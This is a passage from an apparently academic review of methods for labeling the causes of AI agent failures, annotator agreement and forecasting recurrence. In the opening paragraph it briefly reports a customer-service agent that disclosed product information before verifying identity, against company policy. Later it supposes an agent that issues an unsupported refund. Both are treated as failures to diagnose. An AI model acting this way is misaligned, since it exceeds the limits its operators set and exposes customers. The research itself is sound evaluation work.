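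Even a real violation may not have caused the failure. Earlier in the T-shirt run, the agent gave out product information before confirming the customer's identity, which broke company policy. The judge has to decide which problem caused the failure.

In the sales run, one constraint could compare the number of rows received with the number matched, and another could require the finance comparison to come before the report. But if the harness had cut off the line with the row count, AgentRx would have no basis in the tool result for the first constraint.

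### How accurate the labels are

Barke and colleagues compared the judge's categories with those of human annotators. The table shows how often the categories matched when GPT-5 was the judge. The middle column of results uses the same setup for all four sets of runs, and the last column uses whichever setup did best on each set.

| Failed runs | Judge alone | With violation log and category checklist | Best setup |
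|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 30.8% | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Cloud incidents | 58.7% | 59.5% | 65.9% |
| Magentic-One | 35.6% | 42.4% | 46.2% |
| Earlier failure benchmarks | 46.7% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

The extra evidence helps, but even the best setup gives the wrong category for more than half of the retail and Magentic-One runs. The paper also reports that AgentRx was on average 75% better at finding the right step than an adapted version of the Who&When method. Its relative improvement over the same judge working alone ranged from 3% for cloud incidents to 43% for retail.

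The benefit also depends on the model. With o3 as the judge, the log and checklist raised category accuracy from 32.5% to 41.0% in retail but lowered it from 52.6% to 46.7% on the earlier benchmarks. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 5.6 to 8.7 points from the log on cloud and retail runs, and little or nothing on the other two sets.

In retail, accuracy varied greatly by category. With the log, the judge correctly labeled every misread tool output, up from two-thirds with the checklist alone. For misunderstood goals, accuracy rose from 5.6% to 61.1%. The groups are small, with eight and six runs respectively, but the result is encouraging for a taxonomy of reasoning errors because a misreading contradicts something in the trace that a program can often check.

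### What the constraints miss

The judge never correctly identified a request that lacked necessary information, although this was the most common category in retail, with 13 of the 39 failed runs. In one of these runs, the task called for a black lamp without specifying which of several the customer wanted. Such a run may not violate any constraint based on tools, policies and earlier outputs, because the problem is a missing detail. The judge must have given these runs other labels, so it may have overcounted other categories, possibly including misreadings.

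The log can also mislead the judge. In one cloud incident, a query failed because the database service was unreachable. The annotators had labeled this a system failure, but most of the violations in the log concerned whether the agent had used an approved query on the right group of servers. Barke and colleagues offer an optional pass in which a model removes constraints likely to raise false alarms.

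There may be many violations to choose from. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced 356 in the 39 retail runs, or about nine per run. However, a language model checking a constraint is told to treat it as satisfied when the evidence is unclear. This limits false alarms, but the system can then overlook errors where the record is incomplete.

### A rule for labeling

Annotators can deal with some of this uncertainty by recording the contradiction separately from any explanation of it. Each label should include the evidence, the statement or action that conflicts with it, and whether the error is stated or implied. Annotators should mark any claim about what the agent believed or wanted as "inferred". The table applies this rule to the sales run.

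| Field | With the written reasoning | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Step 3: 1,000 rows returned, 4,212 matched | The same |
| Conflicting statement or action | Step 4: the agent writes that it has every order | Step 7: the agent reports the sum of 1,000 orders as the full total |
| Basis | Stated | Implied |
| Belief (inferred) | It took the partial result to be complete | It overlooked the row count, misunderstood it or ignored it |
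| Motive (inferred) | No evidence | No evidence |

The step that annotators mark as the error changes from step 4 to step 7 when the reasoning is missing, so they should also record how much of the reasoning they could see.

Lin and colleagues show that a program can check the observable part of such a label without a language model as judge. For each of their 570 interactive test cases, they specified the facts an agent must establish before acting. An action a counts as supported only if the agent has established every required fact r in the set R(a) beforehand:

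Supported(a) ⇔ every r in R(a) is established before a.

This works for tests that researchers design in advance. For ordinary failed runs, someone has to work out the required facts afterward, by hand or with a system like AgentRx.

Their results also give a reason to be careful when inferring what an agent believed. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, was right in 97.7% of cases when it only had to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead, but it met every requirement in only 60.3% of cases when it had to gather the evidence and take a single action itself. The two sets contained different cases, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, an agent that issues an unsupported refund may know that refunds require evidence, so an annotator who writes that it "did not know the rule" could be wrong.

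Annotators can record guesses about overconfidence or haste in a separate note as ideas for later tests. These guesses should not count toward a category's total, because another annotator could not check them against the trace.

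## Measuring whether annotators agree

A rule for labeling reasoning errors helps only if different people who follow it assign the same labels. Researchers check this by having two or more annotators label the same runs separately and measuring how often their labels match. Matching labels can still be wrong, because annotators can overlook the same things. But when annotators often disagree, any forecast based on their labels depends on who did the labeling.

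### Kappa and its relatives

The simplest measure is the share of runs to which both annotators give the same label. A high share can mislead, since two people who picked labels without reading the traces would also match some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators agree on 70% of runs and would agree on 40% by chance. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.5, so they achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means only as much agreement as expected by chance.

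Chance agreement depends on how often each annotator uses each label. If both put 80% of runs under "misread a result" and 20% under "skipped a check", they will match on 68% of runs by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Agreement on 90% of runs would then give a kappa of only 0.69. Kappa can therefore be low for a category that includes nearly every run, even when annotators rarely disagree about it.

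Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators. Barke and colleagues had three, so they calculated it for each pair and reported the average. Fleiss' kappa handles three or more annotators by averaging the agreement over all pairs and estimating chance agreement from everyone's labels combined. Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It also works when some annotators have skipped some runs, and it can count small disagreements as less serious than large ones, which is useful for step numbers.

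Many papers describe values from about 0.4 to 0.6 as moderate agreement, 0.6 to 0.8 as substantial and anything higher as almost perfect. These cutoffs are conventions, and a label reliable enough for deciding which traces to read may not be reliable enough for forecasting.

### What the studies report

Several of the agreement figures come from studies of other kinds of record. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports experts' judgments of conversations between two agents that each held part of the information needed to solve a puzzle. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) labels failures described in research papers and in GitHub bug reports and code changes. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that carried out whole research projects, from the first idea to a written report. *Repair or Resample?*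 (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SymFail, a collection of 536 failed runs by teams of agents working on web tasks. The MAST figure comes from the review of earlier work in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026).

| Study | What the annotators labeled | Annotators | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues (MAST) | 14 failure modes | Experts | Taxonomy built on 150 traces | κ = 0.88 |
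| Barke and colleagues | Nine root-cause categories | 3 | 30 failed runs | Mean Cohen's κ = 0.89 |
| Fei and colleagues | 45 failure patterns | 3 | 50 runs | κ = 0.85 in the last of five rounds |
| Rahman and colleagues | Whether a run contains a mistake | 2 | 2,518 runs | Cohen's κ = 0.77 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Which step is the first mistake | 2 | 2,518 runs | Cohen's κ = 0.73 |
| Chen and colleagues | Which agent is responsible | 3 | 220 failed runs | α = 0.72 |
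| Chen and colleagues | Which step is decisive | 3 | 220 failed runs | α = 0.64 |
| Li and colleagues | 65 failure types | 2 | 150 failures from GitHub | Cohen's κ = 0.65 |
| Li and colleagues | 65 failure types | 2 | 80 failures from papers | Cohen's κ = 0.72 |
| Luan and colleagues | Main category, out of four | 3 | 536 failed runs | Fleiss' κ = 0.62 |
| Sun and colleagues | Whether every claim has a source | 4 | 100 conversations | Fleiss' κ = 0.398 |

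The samples are small partly because labeling takes so long. Barke and colleagues' annotators spent 20 to 24 minutes on an average run, and labeling all 170 runs took 62.5 hours.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The studies measured agreement under very different conditions, so the table doesn't show that MAST and AgentRx have the clearest categories.

The studies differ in how closely the test matched the material used to develop the categories. Barke and colleagues took their 30 runs from the three domains they had used to develop their nine categories. Their agreement score of 0.89 does not cover the 45 runs they labeled under frozen definitions, which would have been a harder test. Luan and colleagues adapted their four categories from MAST instead of deriving them from their own runs. In Li and colleagues' study, the second annotator trained on separate examples and did not see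 the earlier labels.

Discussion also raises agreement. Fei and colleagues' three experts labeled runs, compared their results and revised the categories, reaching 0.85 in their fifth round. If they used the same 50 runs each time, that figure partly reflects what they remembered from earlier discussions. Li and colleagues report a kappa of only about 0.3 to 0.4 in a pilot, before they rewrote their definitions and added rules for borderline cases. By contrast, Chen and colleagues and Luan and colleagues calculated agreement before the annotators discussed their labels. *Sentry* (2026), a paper on helping agents recover during a run, did the same, and its two annotators still reached 0.82 to 0.89 on three yes-or-no labels.

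The number of possible labels matters too. Rahman and colleagues' figures of 0.77 and 0.73 look almost the same. But if chance agreement on a yes-or-no question is 50%, a kappa of 0.77 means that the annotators matched on about 88% of runs. If a run has 30 steps and each is equally likely to be chosen, chance agreement is about 3%, and a kappa of 0.73 means that they matched on about 74%. (The true chance rates will differ from these round numbers.)

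Luan and colleagues report that all three annotators chose the same step in 73.9% of runs and that at least two did in 95.9%. They did not calculate kappa for the choice of step because step 12 of one run does not correspond to step 12 of another.

Researchers also select and prepare their material differently. Sun and colleagues picked conversations so that both "yes" and "no" would occur for every question, which avoids the very high chance agreement that comes with rare labels. Li and colleagues cut each bug report into single-fault fragments before labeling, so annotators never had to decide which of several errors to label, as anyone labeling a full trace must. Chen and colleagues say they divided their traces evenly among the three annotators, but agreement can be measured only on traces that at least two people have labeled, so it is unclear how many traces their alpha covers.

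### Finer categories, lower agreement

The same annotators can agree more on broad labels than on narrow ones. Rahman and colleagues used two models as judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The kappa between them was 0.66 for the ten families of mistake and 0.30 for the 88 fine categories. People had already marked the steps where the mistakes occurred, so disagreement about location cannot explain the gap.

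In the sales run, for example, one model could label the error at step 4 a misread observation and the other could label it a partly read output. They would then agree on the family (perception) but disagree on the category.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from simple labeling errors by the models. Their kappa was 0.81 on whether each mistake fell in the first, middle or last third of the run, although anyone can work this out from the step number. It was 0.64 on whether a mistake was original or inherited from an earlier one. Models from different companies might agree less, since these two come from the same company and may have similar tendencies.

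Because agreement on the fine categories is low, Rahman and colleagues draw conclusions only from broader labels such as the family. This makes their counts more trustworthy but less useful for prediction. "The agent will misread a partial result" can be tested with a new task, while "the agent will make a perception mistake" covers too many possibilities. Merging categories can also either raise or lower kappa, because annotators will match on at least as many runs as before but will also be more likely to match by chance.

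Annotators can agree even when the list of categories is long. Li and colleagues' annotators reached agreement scores of 0.65 and 0.72 with 65 types, far above 0.30. Each fragment they labeled contained a single fault, and they had written rules for the boundaries between types and an instruction to use the most specific label that the evidence supported. Three types also covered nearly half of the GitHub failures, so many decisions involved only a few familiar labels.

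In Fei and colleagues' study, the gap between broad and narrow labels was smaller. Their automated judge, which could run code and open every file the agent had produced, agreed with human experts at 0.75 on the 45 patterns and 0.83 on the four groups of root causes. A model that read only the transcript, in a single pass, agreed with them at 0.53 and 0.62. Better access to evidence therefore raised agreement more than broader categories did.

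### When a fourth annotator reviews the labels

SymFail shows what can happen to labels after the agreement study. Three annotators independently gave each of the 536 runs a label with four parts:

- every category that applied, from a list of four: breaking a constraint of the task, repeating steps or stalling, leaving a problem in the environment unresolved, and acting inconsistently with a plan or an outcome
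- the main category
- the earliest step where someone could have acted on the error
- the type of that step, such as an agent's decision, a tool call or a tool's result.

All three annotators gave identical labels in 210 runs (39.2%). For every run, a fourth annotator then reviewed the full trace and the other annotations and wrote the final label, and could overrule the other three. In 100 runs (18.66%), the final label did not fully match any of the three originals.

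That figure overstates the disagreement about causes, because a difference in any one of the four parts counts as a mismatch. But the fourth annotator changed 23 of the 210 labels on which the other three had agreed completely. In the 214 runs where two annotators had agreed against one, the fourth annotator sided with the minority 48 times and wrote a new label 42 times. They also removed 16 instances of the first category that all three others had assigned.

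If the fourth annotator was right, three trained people can agree on a label and still be wrong. But the fourth annotator may instead have applied the categories in their own way. A second reviewer separately reviewing the same material would help show which, but Luan and colleagues leave further annotation to future work. The answer matters to anyone who uses the final labels, as Luan and colleagues do in their repair experiments.

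The published figures for the main category are also hard to reconcile. On average, two annotators agreed on it in 89.9% of runs, yet kappa was only 0.62. Those two figures imply chance agreement of about 73%, which is possible only if the annotators gave at least 73% of their labels to a single category. But the largest category in the final labels has only 38% of the runs. The reported number of changed labels is too small to explain the difference, so at least one of these figures may be wrong.

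### One cause or several

Researchers usually treat disagreement between annotators as noise and remove it through discussion, a vote or a senior reviewer. Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that much of this disagreement reflects real ambiguity. In their example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and another thinks that starting with code is acceptable, so the two analysts blame different steps.

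Their dataset, MP-Bench, contains 289 logs from Magentic-One and CaptainAgent. The researchers hired three experts, who had to pass an interview and a trial annotation. Each expert decided whether each step in every log had helped to cause the failure. If so, they explained why and described what the agent should have done. The researchers deliberately left any description of a correct run out of the instructions.

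The experts differed on the failure-inducing step in up to about 60% of cases. Of the steps that at least one expert flagged, all three flagged 16.2%, two flagged 27.8% and only one flagged 56.1%. These percentages leave out the steps that nobody flagged, on which the experts also agreed, so they are not comparable with the kappas in the table.

In and colleagues rank the steps by the share of experts who flagged them, rather than choosing just one, and suggest that developers start at the top. Suppose in the sales run all three experts flag step 6, where the agent skipped the comparison with the finance summary, and one also flags the misreading at step 4. A developer would fix the skipped check first. That might well be the best repair, but it leaves the misreading in place for tasks that have no check. The ranking may partly measure how easy an error is to see, since a skipped instruction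 is easier to spot than an unsupported belief.

Agreement in Li and colleagues' study rose well above the pilot level after they clarified the rules, which suggests that part of the original disagreement was avoidable. But clearer rules can also hide a real choice. If the rule is to mark the earliest error, annotators may all choose step 4, even though the error at step 6 would also have been worth correcting.

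Labels can also depend on an event's role in a failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives the example of a group of agents whose answer keeps changing. This counts as a decision failure if it prevents stable agreement, and as a recovery failure if it moves the group away from a correct answer. A run can have both labels, so two annotators who each record a different one may both be right.

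The evidence from In and colleagues does not show whether the experts' differing choices of step were valid alternatives or mistakes. The experts had no shared rule for choosing a step, so some of the disagreement may come from different definitions. The researchers also found that language models flagged different steps when asked several times. They take this as further evidence that failures have several plausible causes, but random errors by the models would produce the same pattern.

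Rerunning the tasks would be a better test. Researchers could correct one flagged step at a time, let the agent continue, and compare the results with uncorrected reruns. If correcting steps that only one expert flagged led to success about as often as correcting steps that all three flagged, that would support the idea that a failure can have several valid causes. If correcting the steps that only one expert flagged rarely helped, most of those flags were probably mistakes.

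### Are reasoning labels less reliable than tool labels?

Labels for reasoning errors should be harder to agree on than labels for tools because they take more interpretation. No study in the table compares the two directly, but some report separate agreement figures for different labels on the same material.

| Study and material | Labels for a place, source or visible action | Labels that depend more on judging the agent's reasoning |
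|---|---|---|
| Luan and colleagues, failed web tasks | Type of step: 0.81; unresolved problem in the environment: 0.72; repeated or stalled progress: 0.37 | Inconsistent plan, action or outcome: 0.69 |
| Sun and colleagues, conversations | Agent asked its partner for a specific fact: 0.65 | Every claim has a source: 0.40; agents combined both views: 0.69; receiving agent reworked the answer: 0.57 |
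| Li and colleagues, GitHub | Agent or outside fault: 0.71; stage: 0.69 | Capability involved: 0.67 |
| Li and colleagues, research papers | Agent or outside fault: 0.79; stage: 0.61 | Capability involved: 0.63 |

Luan and colleagues' results only partly fit the expectation. The type of step was the most reliable label, but annotators agreed about as much on inconsistent plans and actions as on problems in the environment. Repetition was the least reliable category, although it seems the easiest to see. Annotators can easily tell that an agent has repeated a step, but they also have to decide whether the repeat was justified. Luan and colleagues count a repeat only if the trace had already shown that the plan could not work, and they do not count a single reasonable retry. Of the 123 category assignments that the fourth annotator added, 86 were for repetition.

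The low agreement in Sun and colleagues' study on whether claims had a source is more worrying, because a claim without a source is close to a reasoning error as defined here. They attribute the low agreement to the difficulty of finding every invented value in a long conversation. The question covers all the claims at once, so an annotator who misses one invented number gives the opposite answer to one who finds it. Asking about one claim at a time would probably improve agreement. The majority view of the four experts was steadier than their individual views, and an automated judge agreed with it at 0.71.

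Li and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison because the same two people labeled the same failures in several ways. On the GitHub failures, agreement ranged only from 0.65 for the detailed type to 0.71 for whether the agent or something outside it was at fault. With 150 failures, each figure could easily be off by about 0.1, so the differences may be due to chance. In the full GitHub collection, 65.5% of failures concern carrying out actions and only 10.8% concern reasoning. The 0.67 for capability labels therefore mostly reflects how well the annotators agreed on failures in carrying out actions.

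The experts in Fei and colleagues' study found it easier to agree on failures that leave concrete evidence, such as code that contradicts the final report, than on failures that require a judgment about how well the agent monitored its own work. The researchers therefore treat the group of patterns about depth of thought and adaptability as less certain.

On that account, agreement depends on whether the trace contains something that contradicts the agent. The misread row count in the sales run should be fairly easy to agree on, because annotators can compare the agent's statement with the tool's output. "Settled on one explanation too early" should be harder, because annotators must judge how many explanations a careful agent would have considered. A tool label can also be hard if annotators have to decide whether a tool failed or the agent misused it.

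### A matched comparison

To settle the question, researchers would need to label the same runs both by tool and by reasoning error, under the same conditions. They could draw a few hundred failures at random from several agents and tasks, without removing the confusing ones. They would then write two sets of categories, similar in size and with equally detailed instructions. The annotators should not have helped write either set.

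At least three people would label each run with each set of labels. A separate group should use each set, since someone who has just written "database query tool" may then look for a different reasoning error. The researchers would tell annotators which step to label in half of the runs and let them choose the step in the other half. Comparing the halves would show how much of the disagreement is about the step and how much is about the category.

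The researchers would calculate agreement before any discussion and report the raw percentages and kappa for every category. They could estimate the uncertainty in the difference between the two kappas by recalculating it on repeated random samples of the runs.

Annotators would probably agree more on tool labels than on reasoning labels, because they can copy many of the tool labels from the log. Even perfect agreement on which tool an agent was using would not show that the tool predicts the next failure. But a large gap in agreement would put reasoning labels at a disadvantage in any test of prediction. If a quarter of the runs labeled "treats a partial result as complete" really failed for other reasons, that error would seem to predict failures on new tasks with partial results less reliably than it actually does.

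## Designing a fair test of recurrence

To find out which grouping best predicts new failures, researchers would need to run the same agent, in the same harness, on two sets of tasks:

1. Run the agent on the first set, and keep the successful runs as well as the failed ones.
2. Label the failures by task, by tool and by reasoning error, with different annotators for each.
3. Turn each set of labels into forecasting rules. Each rule assigns a new task to a group and gives the agent's failure rate in that group.
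4. Apply the rules to the second set and write down the forecasts before anyone runs the agent on it.
5. Run the agent on the second set and score the forecasts.

The successful runs matter because ten failures with a spreadsheet tool could come from 12 attempts or from 200.

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) reports a similar test on coding agents. Its forecasts combine each agent's known ability with an estimate of how hard each new task will be, based on the task's description, existing code, tests and reference solution. The paper scores these forecasts with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the best method scored 0.841, compared with 0.718 for forecasts based only on each agent's overall success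 rate. Failures on new tasks are therefore partly predictable, but the study did not use failure labels, so it cannot show which grouping would predict best.

### An outcome that favors no grouping

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a recurrence. Defining it as a repeat of the same reasoning error works for testing a single explanation, which is how Huang and colleagues use it. But this definition makes a comparison between groupings circular, because the outcome is then defined by the same reasoning labels that are supposed to predict it.

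Suppose the sales agent does ten more jobs with the database tool and fails at six. In two it treats a partial result as complete, and in four it uses an outdated table. A forecast of trouble with the database looks mostly wrong if only the same reasoning error counts as a recurrence, but good if any failure with the same tool counts. The second rule also excludes a misread inbox search, which the first would count.

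A more neutral outcome is whether the agent fails the new task's own tests, since nobody has to interpret the trace. But many failures will be unrelated to any of the labels, so researchers will need more tasks to detect a difference. An agent that repeats its old error and then recovers will also count as a success.

Another option is to check whether a correction that fixed an earlier failure also fixes the new one. If a grouping puts two failures together, a correction that fixes one should often fix the other. The choice of corrections can bring the bias back, though. The reasoning label would lead researchers to try an instruction to compare row counts, while the tool label would lead them to try a higher row limit. To avoid this, they would have to try corrections from every grouping on every new failure, and also rerun each failure without a correction for comparison.

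### Recognizing the trigger before the run

A tool label is easy to turn into a forecast, because the task usually shows which tools the agent will need. A reasoning label such as "treats a partial result as complete" describes something the agent does, so it can't be read off a task the agent hasn't attempted. Forecasting the error requires a trigger, the condition in a task under which the error is expected. For the sales run, the trigger is that the data exceed the tool's row limit and the tool reports the full count. An annotator can check both from the task files and the tool's documentation, and should do so without knowing how the agent did on the task.

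People can mistakenly treat information from after the run, or from the answer key, as available beforehand. Ge and colleagues' best forecasts used the reference solution, which a company would not have for a new job. Their forecasts from the problem statement alone had an AUROC of 0.786 on SWE-bench Verified.

Some evidence suggests that the thinking a task requires is a useful basis for forecasts. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 scales for the demands of a question, such as logical reasoning, specialist knowledge and identifying relevant information. A language model rated 16,108 questions on these scales. The researchers used the ratings, and a measure of how easy each answer was to guess, to predict which questions each of 15 models would get right.

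On questions like those used to train the predictor, the ratings and a language model trained on the question text both had an AUROC of about 0.84. When the researchers held out entire tasks, the ratings scored 0.81 and the language model 0.79. When they held out entire benchmarks, the ratings fell to 0.75, but the language model fell much further. Descriptions of what a question requires therefore seem to generalize to unfamiliar material better than patterns in its wording.

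This evidence only indirectly supports grouping failures by reasoning error. The models mostly answered questions instead of acting as agents, and the ratings describe tasks, not past mistakes. Tasks that demand a lot of logical reasoning are also a much broader category than tasks that trigger one particular error.

A reasoning label that specifies what triggers the error also describes a kind of task. Someone sorting failures by task could add a category for "jobs with oversized results" and make exactly the same forecasts. The test therefore compares categories drawn from the study of past errors with categories based on the tasks' subject and tools. To keep the two sets separate, researchers would have to fix the task and tool categories before anyone reads the failures.

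### A worked forecast

Suppose an agent attempts 100 new tasks and fails 20. Half of the tasks use spreadsheets. In 40 of the 100, the agent has to check something before it can safely continue, and annotators have identified this as the trigger for a known reasoning error.

The Brier score measures how far the forecasts were from what happened. If pᵢ is the forecast chance of failure on task i, and yᵢ is 1 if the agent failed and 0 if it succeeded, then for N tasks

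Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who knows only the overall rate gives every task a 20% chance of failure. Each of the 20 failures then adds (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 to the sum, and each of the 80 successes adds 0.2² = 0.04. The total is 16, and dividing by the 100 tasks gives a score of 0.160.

| Forecast based on | Failures in each group | Forecasts | Brier score | AUROC |
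|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate | 20 of 100 | 20% | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| Tool | 12 of 50 spreadsheet tasks, 8 of 50 others | 24% and 16% | 0.158 | 0.56 |
| Trigger | 16 of 40 tasks that need a check, 4 of 60 others | 40% and 6.7% | 0.133 | 0.75 |

Knowing the tool improves the Brier score by about 1%, while knowing the trigger improves it by about 17%.

These figures are too favorable because the forecasts equal the actual failure rates. In a real test, the forecasts would use failure rates from the earlier tasks. Suppose the agent had failed 60% of the earlier tasks with the trigger and 10% of the others. Forecasts using those rates would score 0.150 on the new tasks. If the earlier rates had been 70% and 6.7%, the score would be 0.169, which is worse than ignoring the groups. Forecasts based on a trigger can therefore be bad even when tasks with the trigger are riskier.

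A hundred tasks may also be too few. If four of the 16 failures among the tasks that need a check had instead occurred among the other tasks, the trigger's score would be 0.153, even if the forecasts matched the new failure rates. Researchers should check the difference between the scores on repeated random samples, as they would for kappa.

The two measures can also give different results. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a run would fail from the same model's other attempts at the task. When they added information from the run itself, AUROC rose from 0.894 to 0.923, but the Brier score stayed at 0.103. The extra information improved the ranking of the runs but not the probabilities. Similarly, comparing forecasts based on the tool alone with forecasts based on both the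 tool and the trigger would show whether reasoning labels add anything for a developer who already knows the tool.

### Controls

The groupings being compared should have about the same number of groups. Huang and colleagues sorted the same 961 failures into eight fixed categories and into hundreds of narrower groups, the largest with 11 members. Narrow groups can fit past failures very closely, and one group per failure would fit them perfectly, but a failure rate based on two or three runs predicts the next run poorly. Comparing eight tool groups with 500 reasoning groups would mostly measure the effect of group size.

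Difficulty is harder to control. Tasks that need a check may also be longer, and the agent may fail them for that reason. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested how well difficulty alone predicts failure in 80,036 coding runs. Their predictor used only how often each model failed each task in its other attempts, and it had an AUROC of 0.945. Among runs of the same task by the same model, difficulty alone can't distinguish failures from successes, so the AUROC is 0.5.

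The forecast based on a trigger is also the same for every run of a task, so comparing runs of one task cannot test it. Researchers could instead build pairs of tasks that differ only in the trigger. In one version of the sales job, the tool would return all 4,212 orders, and in the other it would return only 1,000 of them, along with the total count. If the agent failed the second version much more often, the general difficulty of sales reporting could not explain the gap.

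Where such pairs are impractical, researchers can estimate difficulty from other agents' results and check whether adding the trigger predicts failure better than that estimate alone. But if most agents misread partial results, that error is part of what makes the task hard, so adjusting for difficulty could hide a real effect.

The second set should include domains absent from the first, because repeating the same tools and types of job gives the tool and task labels an advantage. Forecasts usually get worse on unfamiliar material. Ge and colleagues' best AUROC for SWE-bench Pro was 0.763 when they trained on other tasks from that benchmark, and 0.696 when they trained only on three other benchmarks. But if every new domain also brings new tools, forecasts based on tool labels can use only the overall failure rate, because there are no past rates for those tools. Researchers should therefore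 report separate scores for new jobs with familiar tools and new jobs with unfamiliar ones.

One run per task is not enough. In Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' three main collections, 22% to 28% of the combinations of model and task had both successful and failed runs. These percentages depend on the number of attempts. If an agent succeeds with probability q on each attempt, the chance of seeing both outcomes in r attempts is

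1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ.

If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a 32% chance of producing both a success and a failure in two attempts, and an 89% chance in ten. Running each new task several times gives a steadier failure rate to compare with the forecast. When researchers estimate the uncertainty, they should treat those runs as one task, since ten runs of one task provide much less information about other tasks than single runs of ten tasks.

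### Labeling successful runs

Agents also make reasoning errors in successful runs. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) describes a debate about a patient in shock from blood loss, in which several agents relied on contradictory facts and still reached the right answer. An error that is equally common in successful and failed runs does little to help predict failure, however often it occurs.

Many studies label only the failures. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) sorted 100 failed debates and attributed 65% of the errors to "collective delusion", in which agents reinforce one another's wrong assumptions. Agents in successful debates may also do this, perhaps with assumptions that happen to be harmless. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) diagnoses only runs below its pass mark, and gives the judging model a reference trace that shows which evidence would have been sufficient. This method is sensible for explaining a failure,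 but the judging model may be more likely to report errors when the run is already known to have failed.

Doctors show this tendency when they review medical cases. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) asked doctors to look for cognitive biases in the reasoning behind the diagnosis in eight ambiguous cases. The doctors reported twice as many biases when the outcome implied that the diagnosis was wrong, and they disagreed about which biases were present.

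Language models can be swayed in a similar way. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges examined the same database migration. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had moved, but one had received a false warning from an earlier screening and still marked the run as failed.

A judge may also flag runs whose errors it cannot see. *trajectory-judge* (2026) inserted faults into correct runs at a simulated support desk. When the faults left the final reply unchanged, a judge that saw only the customer's request and that reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs. It flagged the original, fault-free runs just as often. Without that comparison, the judge might have seemed to detect some of the faults.

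### Failed and successful debates compared

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues labeled successes as well as failures. Their agents debated questions in medicine, finance, ethics and other fields, and also wrote code. The researchers used 3,211 failed debates that lasted more than one round to build a taxonomy with six broad categories: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools or evidence. A debate can have several labels.

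They then compared 500 successful debates with 2,277 of the failures, leaving out the coding tasks and weighting the failures to match the mix of subjects. The table gives the share of debates with each type of error.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
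| Persistent wrong framing (a type of recovery error) | 8% | 60% |
| Premature consensus (a type of consensus error) | 20% | 71% |

Pitre and colleagues conclude that agents in successful debates also make mistakes but recover from them. This makes it doubtful that reasoning errors caused about a third of the failures, as someone who had seen only the failures might have concluded.

However, differences in labeling seriously weaken the comparison. A language model labeled the successful debates without knowing the outcome, but it labeled the failed ones under instructions to find the reason for the failure and to focus on communication, coordination, tool use and recovery. That focus could have lowered the count of reasoning errors in failed debates. Communication errors were more common in successes (34.6%) than in failures (18.4%), which the researchers attribute mainly to minor issues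 that the model labeled only under the outcome-blind instructions. They therefore interpret only the large gaps. The match at 35% could be a result of the different labeling procedures.

Even a large gap between failures and successes may disappear in a fairer comparison. In a separate experiment, Pitre and colleagues had a model label 152 pairs of debates, each with one correct and one incorrect debate on the same question, without access to the outcomes. The model identified premature consensus in 134 of the 304 debates, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect ones. In the earlier comparison, the error was 3.5 times as common in failures as in successes. Two types of recovery error were also split almost evenly in the paired debates.

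Hindsight may explain much of the difference. But pairing the debates by question also removed differences in difficulty, and the researchers used a different labeling model and stricter definitions. They did not include persistent wrong framing in this experiment, so its gap of 8% against 60% has not been checked in the same way.

### Is persistent wrong framing a reasoning error?

Pitre and colleagues apply this label when agents keep a flawed interpretation after a correction or a competing interpretation has appeared. They classify it under recovery, although their definition of a reasoning failure also includes incorrect framing. If it were classified under reasoning, their data would no longer suggest that reasoning errors are equally common in successes and failures.

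Some of these cases are clearly reasoning errors, of the kind Riddell and colleagues call failure to update belief. Medicine has a similar concept, anchoring, which *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes as fixing on an early impression and discounting later information that conflicts with it. *Clarifying the muddle*, a paper on bias in medicine, defines cognitive biases as systematic departures from optimal reasoning and discusses anchoring as one of them.

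Other cases may involve no reasoning error. An agent that keeps its view when another agent merely asserts a different one may be reasoning well, because a competing interpretation is not evidence by itself. The label also applies to the whole group, so it could cover a debate in which a moderator chose the wrong interpretation after some agents had corrected it. Of the 1,993 failed debates with this label, 697 involved a correction that agents ignored or adopted too weakly, which is close to a reasoning error. In another 379, the group adopted a correction and then drifted away from it, which could have several causes.

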